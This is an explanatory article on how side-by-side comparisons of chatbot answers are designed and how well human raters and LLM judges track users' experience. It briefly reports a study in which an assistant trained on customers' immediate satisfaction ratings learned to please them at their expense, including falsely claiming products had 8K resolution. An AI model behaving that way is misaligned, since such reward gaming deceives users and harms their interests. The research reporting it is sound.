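# Human side-by-side evaluation of language models, and whether human raters track user experience better than LLM judges

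## What is a side-by-side evaluation, and what is it supposed to measure?

In a side-by-side evaluation of language models, a person, called the rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or calls a tie, without knowing which system wrote which. Companies that build chatbots use these tests to check whether a new version improves on the old one and how their models compare with competitors' models. Many now give the same job to another language model, which works faster and costs far less. Neither kind of verdict comes from the people who will use the product, so a developer has to know how closely each one matches users' experience.

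*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, contains a typical comparison. Its 87 participants judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One participant had asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. Answer A was a plan with two work blocks that day, a break between them, an evening run-through and a short buffer the next morning, followed by a request for the current time and the exact deadline. Answer B used a stored note that the participant works best around noon, and put the main block at 12:00 to 2:00 and a polishing session at 4:30. On a five-option scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", the participant chose "A much better" and gave no reason.

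Nothing in the prompt makes A the correct answer. Both schedules are sensible, and the same person might have preferred a third with different hours. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) give a plainer example in *ACUTE-EVAL*, which describes a method for comparing whole conversations. The question "What are you doing tonight?" has many good replies that share hardly any words, so a reply's overlap with a reference answer is a poor measure of its quality. People also disagree about quality. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired raters only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, even after giving them written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Random guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

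Without an answer key, a developer could still ask for a single-sided rating, a score for one answer on its own. The trouble is that raters use scales differently. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 evaluations of 200 conversations about films, with several raters scoring each conversation from 1 to 5 on qualities such as satisfaction. Some raters were so much stricter than others that, for most qualities, a simple analysis found no reliable difference between conversations at all. Once the analysis allowed for each rater's habitual strictness, a common ordering appeared. Their statistical model shows why comparison helps:

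rating = overall average + quality of the conversation + leniency of the rater + noise

When one rater scores two conversations, subtracting one score from the other cancels the average and the rater's leniency, leaving the difference in quality plus noise. In a side-by-side evaluation, the rater judges that difference directly by choosing between the two conversations.

In practice, side-by-side comparison detects more differences between systems than scoring does in some tests, but not in others. On conversations about Wikipedia topics, Li and colleagues found statistically significant differences between 8 pairs of systems by comparison and 6 by scores. When raters judged how engaging the systems were in personal small talk, scores separated 5 of 9 pairs, comparisons of conversations with humans separated 3, and comparisons of conversations that each system held with itself separated all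 9. Comparison also doesn't record how good the answers are, because a rater who picks the better of two useless answers leaves the same record as one who picks the better of two excellent ones.

### From handwriting samples to chatbots

The mathematics of paired comparison is much older than chatbots. The psychologist Louis L. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. His 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the observation that a person shown the same pair twice may choose differently. Thurstone assumed that the excellence an observer perceives in a sample varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, following a bell curve. If sample A has a higher typical value than sample B, A wins most of their comparisons but loses some, and the share it wins shows how far apart the two typical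 values are.

In the simplest version all samples fluctuate equally and independently, and the distance is

S(A) − S(B) = 1.414 × x

where x is the point on the standard bell curve that has the observed share of A's wins below it. An even split gives x = 0 and no distance. If A wins 76% of the time, x is about 0.71 and the distance is one unit, the unit being the typical size of the fluctuation for a single sample. Only differences enter the equation, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Many current rankings of chatbots rest on a close relative of this equation, the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a slightly different curve.

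Dialogue researchers took up paired comparison because their systems had no answer key either, and ACUTE-Eval turned it into a standard procedure in 2019. Three years later, it became central to commercial development. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained InstructGPT to write answers that the second model scored highly. In the main test, raters also compared answers, and they preferred those of the largest InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

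Raters' preferences were now used both to train models and to evaluate them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already called this "perilous", since a model can learn its raters' quirks and then score well with the same people. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by hiring a separate group of raters who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did. But the new raters were also contractors reading prompts that other people had written.

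An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to do a human rater's job, either scoring one answer or choosing between two. Developers use LLM judges mostly because they are cheap and fast. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an audit of automated testing for customer-service agents, reports that a test in which one model plays the customer and another grades the conversation costs a few cents per transcript. Developers can run such a test after every change. They usually validate the judge by showing that it agrees with human raters, which leaves open whether those raters agree with users.

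### Four meanings of user experience

"User experience" can mean at least four different things, and the person with the presentation could have supplied evidence on any of them.

That person did give an immediate rating after reading the answers. Such ratings are the easiest kind of evidence to collect, and they come from the right person, but they can be shallow. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) combined users' ratings with interviews about the same chats. Users were much more lenient in their ratings than in the interviews, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the sentiment of what they said.

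Another possible measure of user experience is what people do later, such as whether they come back to the assistant next week, rephrase the question, or give up. Companies can observe this at scale with an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to two versions of a product and compares outcomes. Users don't have to fill in a form, but their behaviour needs interpretation. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) used people's decisions to continue or end a conversation to help predict their satisfaction. Such a model has to account for people leaving both when they have what they need and when they have lost hope of getting it.

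Another thing to measure is success at the task, such as whether the slides got finished. Satisfaction is a poor guide to success, at least in the conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues studied, in which simulated customers dealt with retail and airline agents. Three human raters scored 150 of these conversations for satisfaction, and largely automatic checks established whether the agent had done what the customer needed. Of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating carried practically no information about success. An LLM judge that saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the booking or order system did better on a larger set, where 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. No real customer took part, and the panel was rating how the service came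 across, so the result does not show that human raters are worse than LLM judges at spotting failure when asked to look for it.

The last meaning is the user's considered view once they know the consequences. A shopper may like a confident recommendation and later regret the purchase. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant and customers simulated by a language model. They trained the assistant on ratings that the customers gave before learning how their purchases turned out. Satisfaction rose during training, while the customers' real benefit, which depended on whether the product met their needs and at what price, fell sharply. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer required, when neither did. Because the customers were simulated, the experiment shows that satisfaction and benefit can diverge,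 but not how often they do among real shoppers.

### Reliability, validity and the person judging

A good measurement is both reliable and valid. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is how well they capture what they are meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

Even users judging their own answers are only moderately reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when their first preference was slight. The sample is small, but the limit is general because no rater or judge can perfectly predict a user who sometimes reverses a verdict. Averaging over several raters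 improves reliability. For satisfaction in the film conversations, Müller and colleagues put it at 0.30 for a single rater and 0.69 for the average of about five, where 1 means the scores reflect only differences between conversations.

Averaging ratings does not make them valid. The panel in *GAUGE* agreed well, with a score of 0.79 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but its ratings were useless as a sign of task success. They may still have been valid as a record of how pleasant the conversations seemed. Validity depends on both the intended use and the question put to the rater. When Li and colleagues asked which of two speakers was more interesting, one wording produced 86.7% agreement, while asking who was "more boring" produced 69.6%. They kept the wordings with the highest agreement, but warned that agreement does not guarantee that raters read a question as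 its author meant it. Thurstone's scale has the same limit. Looking back on his work in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone described the scale's unit as "frankly subjective" and pointed to its "formal checks of internal consistency", which test whether the judgments are consistent with one another, whatever they are about.

When the goal is to measure user experience, much of the threat to validity comes from who is judging. A first-party rater judges the answer to their own question. A third-party rater did not write the prompt and does not need the answer. Researchers try to close this gap with instructions. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), for example, told its raters to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves and to say how happy they would be with each response. But a stranger reading the request about the presentation still cannot tell whether its author would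 find the remark about working best at noon helpful or presumptuous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT's raters might misread what a customer had wanted.

Chu and colleagues measured how closely outsiders' grades match the grades users give. Their 51 users brought their own questions to human helpers acting as a search assistant, then graded the conversations. Three outsiders later graded the same conversations. On a five-grade scale, the outsiders' median grade matched the user's in 33% of conversations, or 62% when the researchers merged the top two grades. When two outsiders agreed and the third dissented, the user sided with the dissenter 37% of the time on the full scale. The outsiders did better at ordering conversations: for pairs that the same user had graded differently, their combined grades matched the user's order 71% of the time. Part of that improvement is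 due to chance, because it is easier to guess the order of two conversations than one grade out of five. Still, it suggests that outsiders can often tell which of two conversations a user liked more, even when they misjudge how much the user liked either. Many of the large disagreements arose because users found a reply too short or too long and outsiders did not mind.

### The question for the evidence

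When companies report human evaluation, they usually mean evaluation by third-party raters. Apple (2024) says it focuses on such evaluation because the results are "highly correlated to user experience in our products", but it gives no figure for the correlation. To test whether human raters track user experience better than LLM judges do, we need to see which is closer to users' experience when the two disagree.

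Testing whether human raters track user experience better than LLM judges requires verdicts from users, human strangers and LLM judges, but many studies have only two of the three. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares an LLM judge with users. The judge, an older OpenAI model, matched users on 58.1% of the pairs where they had a clear preference, barely better than the 55.0% it would have scored by always choosing the answer written without stored memories. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so ordinary chat may be easier to judge. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges predicted whether users would like parts of a personalised research report no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Neither study shows that human strangers would have done better.

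*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) has the opposite gap, because its comparison includes no verdict from a user. Third-party raters chose which of two systems they thought the user would find more satisfying, and their choices were compared with those of two LLM judges. The human raters agreed with each other 47.4% of the time and with the judges 59.0% of the time. The judges were therefore at least as good as another human at predicting a typical rater's choice, though part of the difference comes from ties, which the humans declared in 22% of their ratings and the judges rarely declared. To test whether human raters or LLM judges track user experience better, a study needs the user, a third-party rater and an LLM judge to assess the same pair of answers. It also has to specify whether the user's assessment is a rating, a behaviour, a finished task or a view formed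 later.

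## How is a fair anonymous comparison set up?

A side-by-side comparison is fair if the same answer would win regardless of which side of the screen it appeared on or which company's model wrote it. The developer chooses prompts, generates both answers under equal conditions, hides the models' names, randomises which side each answer appears on, and collects a verdict with a reason. An error at any step can make one model the clear winner even though users would not find it better.

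### Prompts and answers

A model that is better at one kind of request may be worse at another, so the choice of prompts can decide the result. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends using requests that users actually sent over examples that developers find convenient. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on for a code editor that offers programmers two completions of the code they are writing and counts the accepted one as a vote. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.62 with a ranking from public votes on programming questions, but of 0.10 or less with rankings from three standard sets of test problems. Between web-application work and algorithm problems, 31% of the models' win rates against one another shifted by more than 16.6 percentage points, compared with only about 7% between Python and other programming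 languages.

Real prompts also contain private information, and removing it changes the sample. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, where visitors write whatever they like. Before publishing the data, the team drops every conversation in which a language model detects personal details, about 5% of the total. The remaining prompts are probably less personal than those people send to their own assistants, and strangers find personal requests hardest to judge.

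Both models should answer under the same conditions, with the same conversation history, tools and length limits. A single setting can strongly affect which model raters prefer. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared a chatbot that had to write at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply with an otherwise identical copy that had no such minimum. Raters who read whole conversations preferred the chatbot with the minimum 77% of the time.

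A fair comparison may require a different prompt for each model. Chi and colleagues found that chat models, which learn to write from left to right, often failed to fill a gap in the middle of a program, mostly because they repeated code or broke its layout. A different prompt raised one model's success rate on test problems from 7.4% to 49%. A developer choosing between two products should give each model the prompt it would have in the product, while a researcher comparing the models themselves has more reason to use the same prompt for both.

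### Hiding the models' identities

Labels change how people judge the same text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated the quality of pieces of advice. The average score was 3.91 among those who believed a person had written the advice and 3.60 among those who believed an AI had. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers chose between literary passages by people and by AI. When the researchers swapped the labels, the share choosing the AI's passage rose to 61.5%. Both experiments used the labels "human" and "AI", so they do not measure the effect of a company's name, but a rater with a favourite assistant may well react to its name in the same way. Public comparison sites usually reveal the models' names only after the vote.

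A model can be identifiable even when its name is hidden. Some answers mention the model or its maker, and a developer can find and remove these. Style is harder to deal with. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a trained classifier identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal was in word choice and some was in formatting, and accuracy stayed above 90% after rephrasing or translation. Human raters have not had the classifier's training, but someone who reads hundreds of answers from the same two models may start to recognise them.

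Recognising a model by its style seems to affect how LLM judges rank its answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight LLM judges on 200 medical questions. With names hidden, the judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 places in a ranking. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%, so most of it came from the text itself. The experiment had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would have a bias of the same size.

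A good compromise is to display both answers in the same font and window and leave their contents alone. Stripping out headings, bullet points and emoji would improve the blinding by making the answers look alike, but raters would then be judging something that users never see.

Speed can also reveal which model is responding, or win it votes directly. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a site where people compare working programs, shows the results only when both models have finished, and Copilot Arena does the same with its completions. The votes then don't reflect speed, which users care about, so the developer has to measure it separately.

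### Randomising the order

A response's position can affect users' choices more than its quality does. Copilot Arena stacks its two completions vertically, and users accepted the top one 86% of the time, partly because it took one key to accept, while the bottom one took two. But users spent a median of 6 seconds before accepting the top completion, so they were not all accepting it by reflex.

Chi and colleagues randomised the order so that the habit of choosing the top completion wouldn't favour either model, but the habit still makes the votes less informative. Suppose some votes always go to the top completion and the rest depend on quality alone. For the top completion to win 86% of the time, 72% of votes must be habitual. Half of those go to each model, so a model that would win 70% of comparisons on quality alone would win only about 56%. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code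 Evaluation* (2026) kept only votes for the second completion, from users who had presumably looked at both. This gives cleaner votes but discards most of them.

Hired raters can show the opposite tendency and favor the second answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Perhaps the answer they had just read made a stronger impression, or stronger models had written more of the second answers. Strictly randomizing the order of the answers would have ruled out the latter explanation.

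### Choosing the response format

The simplest format is a forced choice between A and B. Wang and colleagues used six options, with "much better", "better" and "slightly better" for each side. They left out a tie option so that raters would look for small differences instead of staying neutral. Some of the ties that raters couldn't record individually appeared in the averages instead. When the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each task, 22% of tasks came out at zero because the raters had chosen opposite sides. They dropped these tasks from their training data, but such tasks should stay in an evaluation because they are evidence that the two models are about equally good.

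A tie option lets raters report that they see no difference, but hurried raters may overuse it. It also doesn't distinguish two excellent answers from two useless ones, so a "both bad" option is needed to separate these cases. Wang and colleagues offered a similar option, "neither response is valid", for pairs so poor that choosing a winner would be pointless.

Five- and seven-point scales record how strong a preference is as well as its direction. Adding a tie in the middle of the six options above makes a seven-point scale. Strength is useful because, as the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested, people reverse slight preferences more often than strong ones. But one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so these scales share some of the problems of single-sided ratings. Three options are enough if a developer only needs to know which model wins,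 but finding serious failures requires the finer scale.

Wang and colleagues also had raters score each answer on its own from 1 to 5 before choosing between the two. The gap in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference, though the same people gave both in one sitting and probably tried to be consistent. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still shared a preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases, so choosing picks up differences smaller than one step on the scale. Asking for scores as well takes longer but shows whether either answer was any good.

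### Recording reasons

Raters' reasons help a developer find out why a model won. When the chatbot that had a minimum reply length won, Smith and colleagues' raters often used words such as "information" and "detailed", which suggested that the length of its replies had influenced their choice.

A written reason is weaker evidence about any single verdict, as Wu found in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Fifty participants chose between two AI answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that correctly mentioned Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the "morning star". When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". The explanation page showed only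 one answer, so the experiment also tested memory and trust in the website. Keeping both answers on the screen while raters write should reduce the problem.

The wording of a request for comments also affects how much raters write. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues replaced a general comment box with a request to explain the decision. The response rate rose by 130%, and the average participant wrote 177 words instead of 52. The redesigned evaluation also took 16 minutes longer, and only five people tested each version.

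### Does the method change the result?

Smith and colleagues tested five ways of evaluating chatbots on three pairs of models. In two of the methods, raters chatted with one model, marking each reply as good or not and then scoring the whole conversation from 1 to 5. In the third, they chatted with two models at once and chose between two replies at every turn. In the last two, they compared finished conversations, which the models had held either with people or with copies of themselves. Each pair matched the same chatbot with a different opponent, which was either a copy of it without a minimum reply length, a model about one-thirtieth its size, or a version not trained on dialogue. The table gives the chatbot's win rate on questions about which model raters preferred. For the methods with one model at a time, the researchers drew ratings of each model at random and counted how often the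 chatbot's rating was higher.

| Method | Against copy with no minimum length | Against much smaller model | Against model without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a reply at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare conversations with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Mark each reply of one model | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score one model's whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

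No method was best in every comparison. Choosing at every turn revealed the weakness of the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense to the person who had just spoken to it. Scoring whole conversations was slightly better at distinguishing the large model from the small one. But these scores varied considerably with the day researchers collected them, so a developer should not compare this week's scores for a new model with last month's scores for an old one.

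The researchers treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method, because they expected the chatbot to be better than its opponents. They also chose ways of combining the turns that widened the gaps. With a plain average over every turn, the figures in the first row would be 63%, 48% and 80%. A more sensitive method is also not necessarily more valid. Side-by-side raters favoured the longer replies far more strongly than people who saw one model at a time did, probably because the difference in length was easier to see. A chatbot's users normally see only one reply, so the 58% may describe their experience better.

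Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared six methods on eight texts by four models. Twenty participants, five for each of four scoring methods, gave scores from 1 to 5, answered yes-or-no questions about quality, picked the best and worst of four texts, or compared every possible pair. The researchers added the other two methods, written comments and interviews, to each of these four. GPT-4 came first and Mistral last overall under every scoring method. Luminous-Base came second under paired comparison, and Llama 2 came second under the other three. With five people per method, this difference could easily be chance.

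The costs differed more. The researchers estimated that a properly sized study of the four models would cost €169 with scores and €3,673 with paired comparison. Much of the gap arises because eight texts make 28 pairs, which took about an hour to judge, while scoring the eight texts took 26 minutes. Some participants became tired and started skimming. A company comparing two models would have only one pair per prompt, so it would avoid this increase. The estimates also assume that paired comparison needs 299 people and scoring needs 32, numbers based on five people's responses for each method.

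### Long conversations and agents

Most side-by-side tests show one prompt and two replies, so they miss problems that take time to appear, such as repetition, contradiction and forgotten instructions. In Smith and colleagues' test, the first turn or two barely separated the models, perhaps because they consisted of greetings. The large chatbot clearly lost to the small one at first, apparently because it was less likely to say "Hi", but it did better in later turns.

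One way to include longer conversations is to give both models the same history and compare their next replies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) does this, asking raters only about the last reply. This keeps the earlier conversation the same for both models but doesn't show how a model's own mistakes affect its later replies. Choosing a reply at every turn has a related weakness, because the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation and each model continues from a mixture of both models' replies. If each model instead holds its own conversation, its mistakes can build up as they would in real use. The user may then say different things to each, so the developer needs more conversations to tell differences between the models from chance. Raters also have to read both conversations in full before they judge. In Smith and colleagues' data, later replies were more closely related to the final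 score, which suggests that people gave more weight to what they had just read.

One-turn tests are even less informative for agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. A good opening plan is little evidence of whether an agent will recover from an error an hour later. Commey recommends checking the whole run, including the choice of tools and any irreversible actions, in an isolated copy of the system. For a fair comparison, each agent must start from an identical copy. Raters need to see the result of the work as well as the agent's account of it. On BigCodeArena, they can run the programs, try them out and edit the code before voting. Without such access, raters can easily overlook failed tasks, as the panel in *GAUGE* did.

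### Comparisons on live traffic

A company can also run blind comparisons inside its product. According to *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI's announcement of a new version of its chatbot, the company moved a growing share of traffic on its website, its apps and the social network X to preliminary versions of the model from 1 to 14 November 2025, without telling users. During this period it ran "continuous blind pairwise evaluations on live traffic", in which the new model was preferred to the previous one 64.78% of the time.

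Live traffic provides realistic prompts, but xAI left out most of what a reader would need to interpret the figure. It did not report whether users, hired raters or language models gave the verdicts, how many verdicts there were, or how it counted ties. If 20% of the verdicts were ties and xAI excluded them, the new model won only about 52% of all comparisons. The figure may also combine results from several preliminary versions, any of which may differ from the one xAI released.

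If users did give the verdicts, the raters were judging answers to their own real requests, which is rare in offline evaluations. The test would still differ from an A/B test, because it interrupts normal use to show two answers and ask for a preference. xAI published no figures on whether people given the new model returned more often or finished more of their tasks.

Another difficulty with live comparisons is that most people do not vote. Copilot Arena collected 11,604 votes while serving more than 4.5 million suggestions. Users had to wait for the slower of the two models, and they were less likely to accept either completion after a longer wait. The votes therefore over-represent cases where the models were fast and the programmer was willing to choose.

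### A small design worked through

Suppose a company wants to compare a new version of its assistant with the current one, using three hired raters. It draws 300 prompts from last month's logs and removes personal details. To match real use, the set includes 120 quick questions, 90 writing tasks, 60 coding tasks and 30 conversations of several turns. Each model answers each prompt once, with the settings it would have in the product, and the company keeps that answer even if a second attempt would have been better.

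Each of the three raters judges all 300 pairs, which gives 900 verdicts. Three raters cannot split evenly between two orders on a single prompt, so the company balances the orders across prompts. On 150 prompts, two raters see the new model's answer on the left and one sees it on the right. On the other 150, one sees it on the left and two see it on the right. The raters take turns being the one who sees the different order, 50 times each in each half, so every rater sees the new model's answer 150 times on each side. The company applies the same rotation within each type of task, and shuffles the prompts separately for each rater so that tiredness does not always affect the same prompts.

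Raters choose from five options, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. They tick a separate box if both answers are bad, and give a one-sentence reason while both are still on the screen. Before anyone starts, the company decides to count a tie as half a win for each model. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Position of new model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
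|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 250 | 80 | 120 | 64.4% |
| Right | 210 | 80 | 160 | 55.6% |
| Total | 460 | 160 | 280 | 60.0% |

The nine-point gap between the first two rows is the effect of position. If the new model had always appeared on the left, the company would have reported 64.4%. The balanced figure is 60.0%, and it is less certain than it would be with 900 independent verdicts, because the three verdicts on each prompt are not independent tests of the models.

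After the raters finish judging, the company can check the blinding by telling them that one model was new and asking them to pick out its answers in a few pairs. If they are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. A much higher rate suggests that it failed but doesn't prove it, since raters may assume that the better answer came from the newer model.

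## What are raters told to look for, and who should they be?

Raters who receive only two answers and a scale will each apply their own idea of "better". One may reward a friendly tone, while another ignores tone and checks the facts. Companies therefore write grading guidelines on which qualities to judge and how to weigh them. But raters who follow the guidelines can still reward a false answer if they don't notice the error.

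### What grading guidelines contain

Ouyang and colleagues published much of what InstructGPT's raters read before the final evaluation. The raters judged whether answers were helpful (following the user's intention), truthful (accurate and not misleading) and harmless (doing no damage to people, property or the environment).

Because such definitions are vague, the researchers added examples. An answer should not assume that "football" means the American game. A polite reply to an email should not invent a reason for declining, but a letter to Socrates may make up its context. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should say that she didn't, and replying that the reason is unclear counts as misleading.

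When these qualities conflicted, the guidelines usually required raters to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer to the more helpful one. Raters could choose the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. When two similarly helpful answers were false or harmful in different ways, raters marked down the one more likely to hurt the user, or called a tie if they could not tell. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

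OpenAI gave raters a different order of priorities when it collected training data, telling them to put helpfulness first. InstructGPT was therefore trained on one definition of a better answer and tested on another. A reader who knows only that "human raters preferred" a model cannot tell which definition the raters used.

For its 2026 models, Apple had in-house graders judge answers on dimensions including instruction following, truthfulness and, for prompts with a picture, image understanding, as well as presentation. To compare dictation systems, Apple asked for a preference on overall quality and on six narrower dimensions, such as punctuation, layout and the handling of hesitations. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a further check on whether an answer sounds native to the user's region, which only someone who knows that region well can apply. An answer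 about sport for a British user should use "football" rather than "soccer", for example, and graders could flag foreign terms or unnatural phrases.

Companies and researchers disagree about what raters should consider. Apple includes presentation, but the raters in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) saw raw text and were told to ignore the symbols for headings, bullet points and bold type. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents, raters judged one named quality at a time and were warned that a conversation could fail the task and still win. This is a good way to study a single quality, but a win is then poor evidence that an agent serves its users better.

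### From separate judgments to a verdict

Guidelines that split quality into dimensions also need a rule for combining the scores. When Apple evaluated summaries of emails, messages and notifications in 2024, it sampled 750 responses for each use and had graders score them on five dimensions. A summary counted as "good" only if all five were good, and as "poor" if any one was poor. Under this rule, elegant wording cannot make up for a false statement. The rule is also strict. If a model did well on each dimension 90% of the time, and the dimensions were unrelated, only 59% of its summaries would be "good". In practice, a summary that does well on one dimension tends to do well on the others, so the true figure would be higher, but averaging the scores would still give a very different number for the same summaries.

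An invented example shows how the rule can reverse a verdict. A traveller leaves Tokyo at 11 a.m. on a Saturday in January on a ten-hour flight, and asks a chatbot when they will land in Los Angeles and how to work it out. Answer A is friendly and well laid out, explains every step, and concludes that they will land at 4 a.m. on Sunday. Answer B reads, "You land at 4 a.m. on Saturday." B is right, because Los Angeles is 17 hours behind Tokyo in January, but it leaves out the working. Suppose a rater scores both answers from 1 to 5:

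| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 5 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 2 | 5 |
| Presentation | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 11 |
| Result under Apple's 2024 rule | Poor | Neutral |

If the guidelines require raters to add up the scores, A wins. If the guidelines instead require them to treat 1 and 2 as poor, 3 as neutral, and 4 and 5 as good, and then apply Apple's rule, B wins, even though the raters' opinion of each answer is the same. InstructGPT's raters would probably have chosen B too, but they would first have had to decide whether one wrong word made A only "slightly" less truthful.

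Some researchers give raters criteria but no formula for combining them. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared research reports with four dimensions in mind. The researchers set no weights because they wanted to learn how people trade the dimensions off for different questions. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), raters had a checklist but were not allowed to count which answer satisfied more items. They could call a tie only when neither answer had a clear advantage, not when they were unsure. Letting raters weigh the criteria themselves suits tasks where priorities vary, but two raters can both follow the guidelines perfectly and still disagree.

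A checklist can also change what raters care about. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, one group of crowd workers scored answers by whatever criteria they liked, while another checked them for specific errors before giving an overall score. For almost every type of error, the second group's scores were more closely related to the errors. Their scores may be further from a user's first impression, since users don't start with a checklist, but closer to what the user would think after discovering the errors.

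### Why raters miss errors

The same researchers studied which errors lower an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. This may be because raters don't mind false statements very much, or because they often fail to see them.

To test whether confident wording hides errors, the researchers secretly instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

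| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers had designed the experiment, so they were not neutral judges. They also checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences between their figures for the three styles could be chance. But the gap between the two groups is very large for the normal and authoritative answers, which suggests that the crowd workers overlooked most of the errors.

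Specialist knowledge can change which system wins. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated translations from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Professional translators read each sentence in the context of its document and marked up to five errors in it. The penalty was one point for a minor error, five for a major error and 25 for a hopelessly garbled sentence. Minor punctuation errors deducted only a tenth of a point, but leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma" was a major error because it changes the meaning.

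The English–German test included three human translations and seven machine translations. The competition's own raters, a mixture of researchers and translators, ranked the human translations first, fourth and last. The professionals who marked errors ranked them first, second and third. For Chinese–English, the competition used crowd workers, who compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. They ranked a human translation last of the nine entries they rated, while the professionals ranked it second of ten. The crowd workers' and professionals' rankings of the Chinese–English systems were negatively correlated.

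These comparisons changed both the raters and the method, so Freitag and colleagues also asked crowd workers and a separate group of professionals to score the translations on the same 0–6 scale. The crowd workers ranked that Chinese–English human translation seventh, and the professionals again ranked it second. The professionals' simple scores produced nearly the same ranking as the detailed error marking, which suggests that knowing how to translate mattered more than the method. The crowd workers' average scores for the English–German systems were also much closer together, within half a point of one another, while the professionals' averages spanned 1.8 points. Noise may explain part of the difference in rankings, because each sentence received one crowd rating and three professional ones.

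Linguists had paraphrased one of the German translations as freely as possible, and the professionals still preferred it to every machine translation. Crowd workers ranked it below two of the machine translations, perhaps because a literal translation is easier to check. Most of the automatic measures that Freitag and colleagues tested came closer to the professionals' ranking than the competition's human ratings did, so a human rating is not always better than an automatic one. WMT has since used error marking by professionals as the standard for testing automatic measures, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023).

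### What different raters can notice

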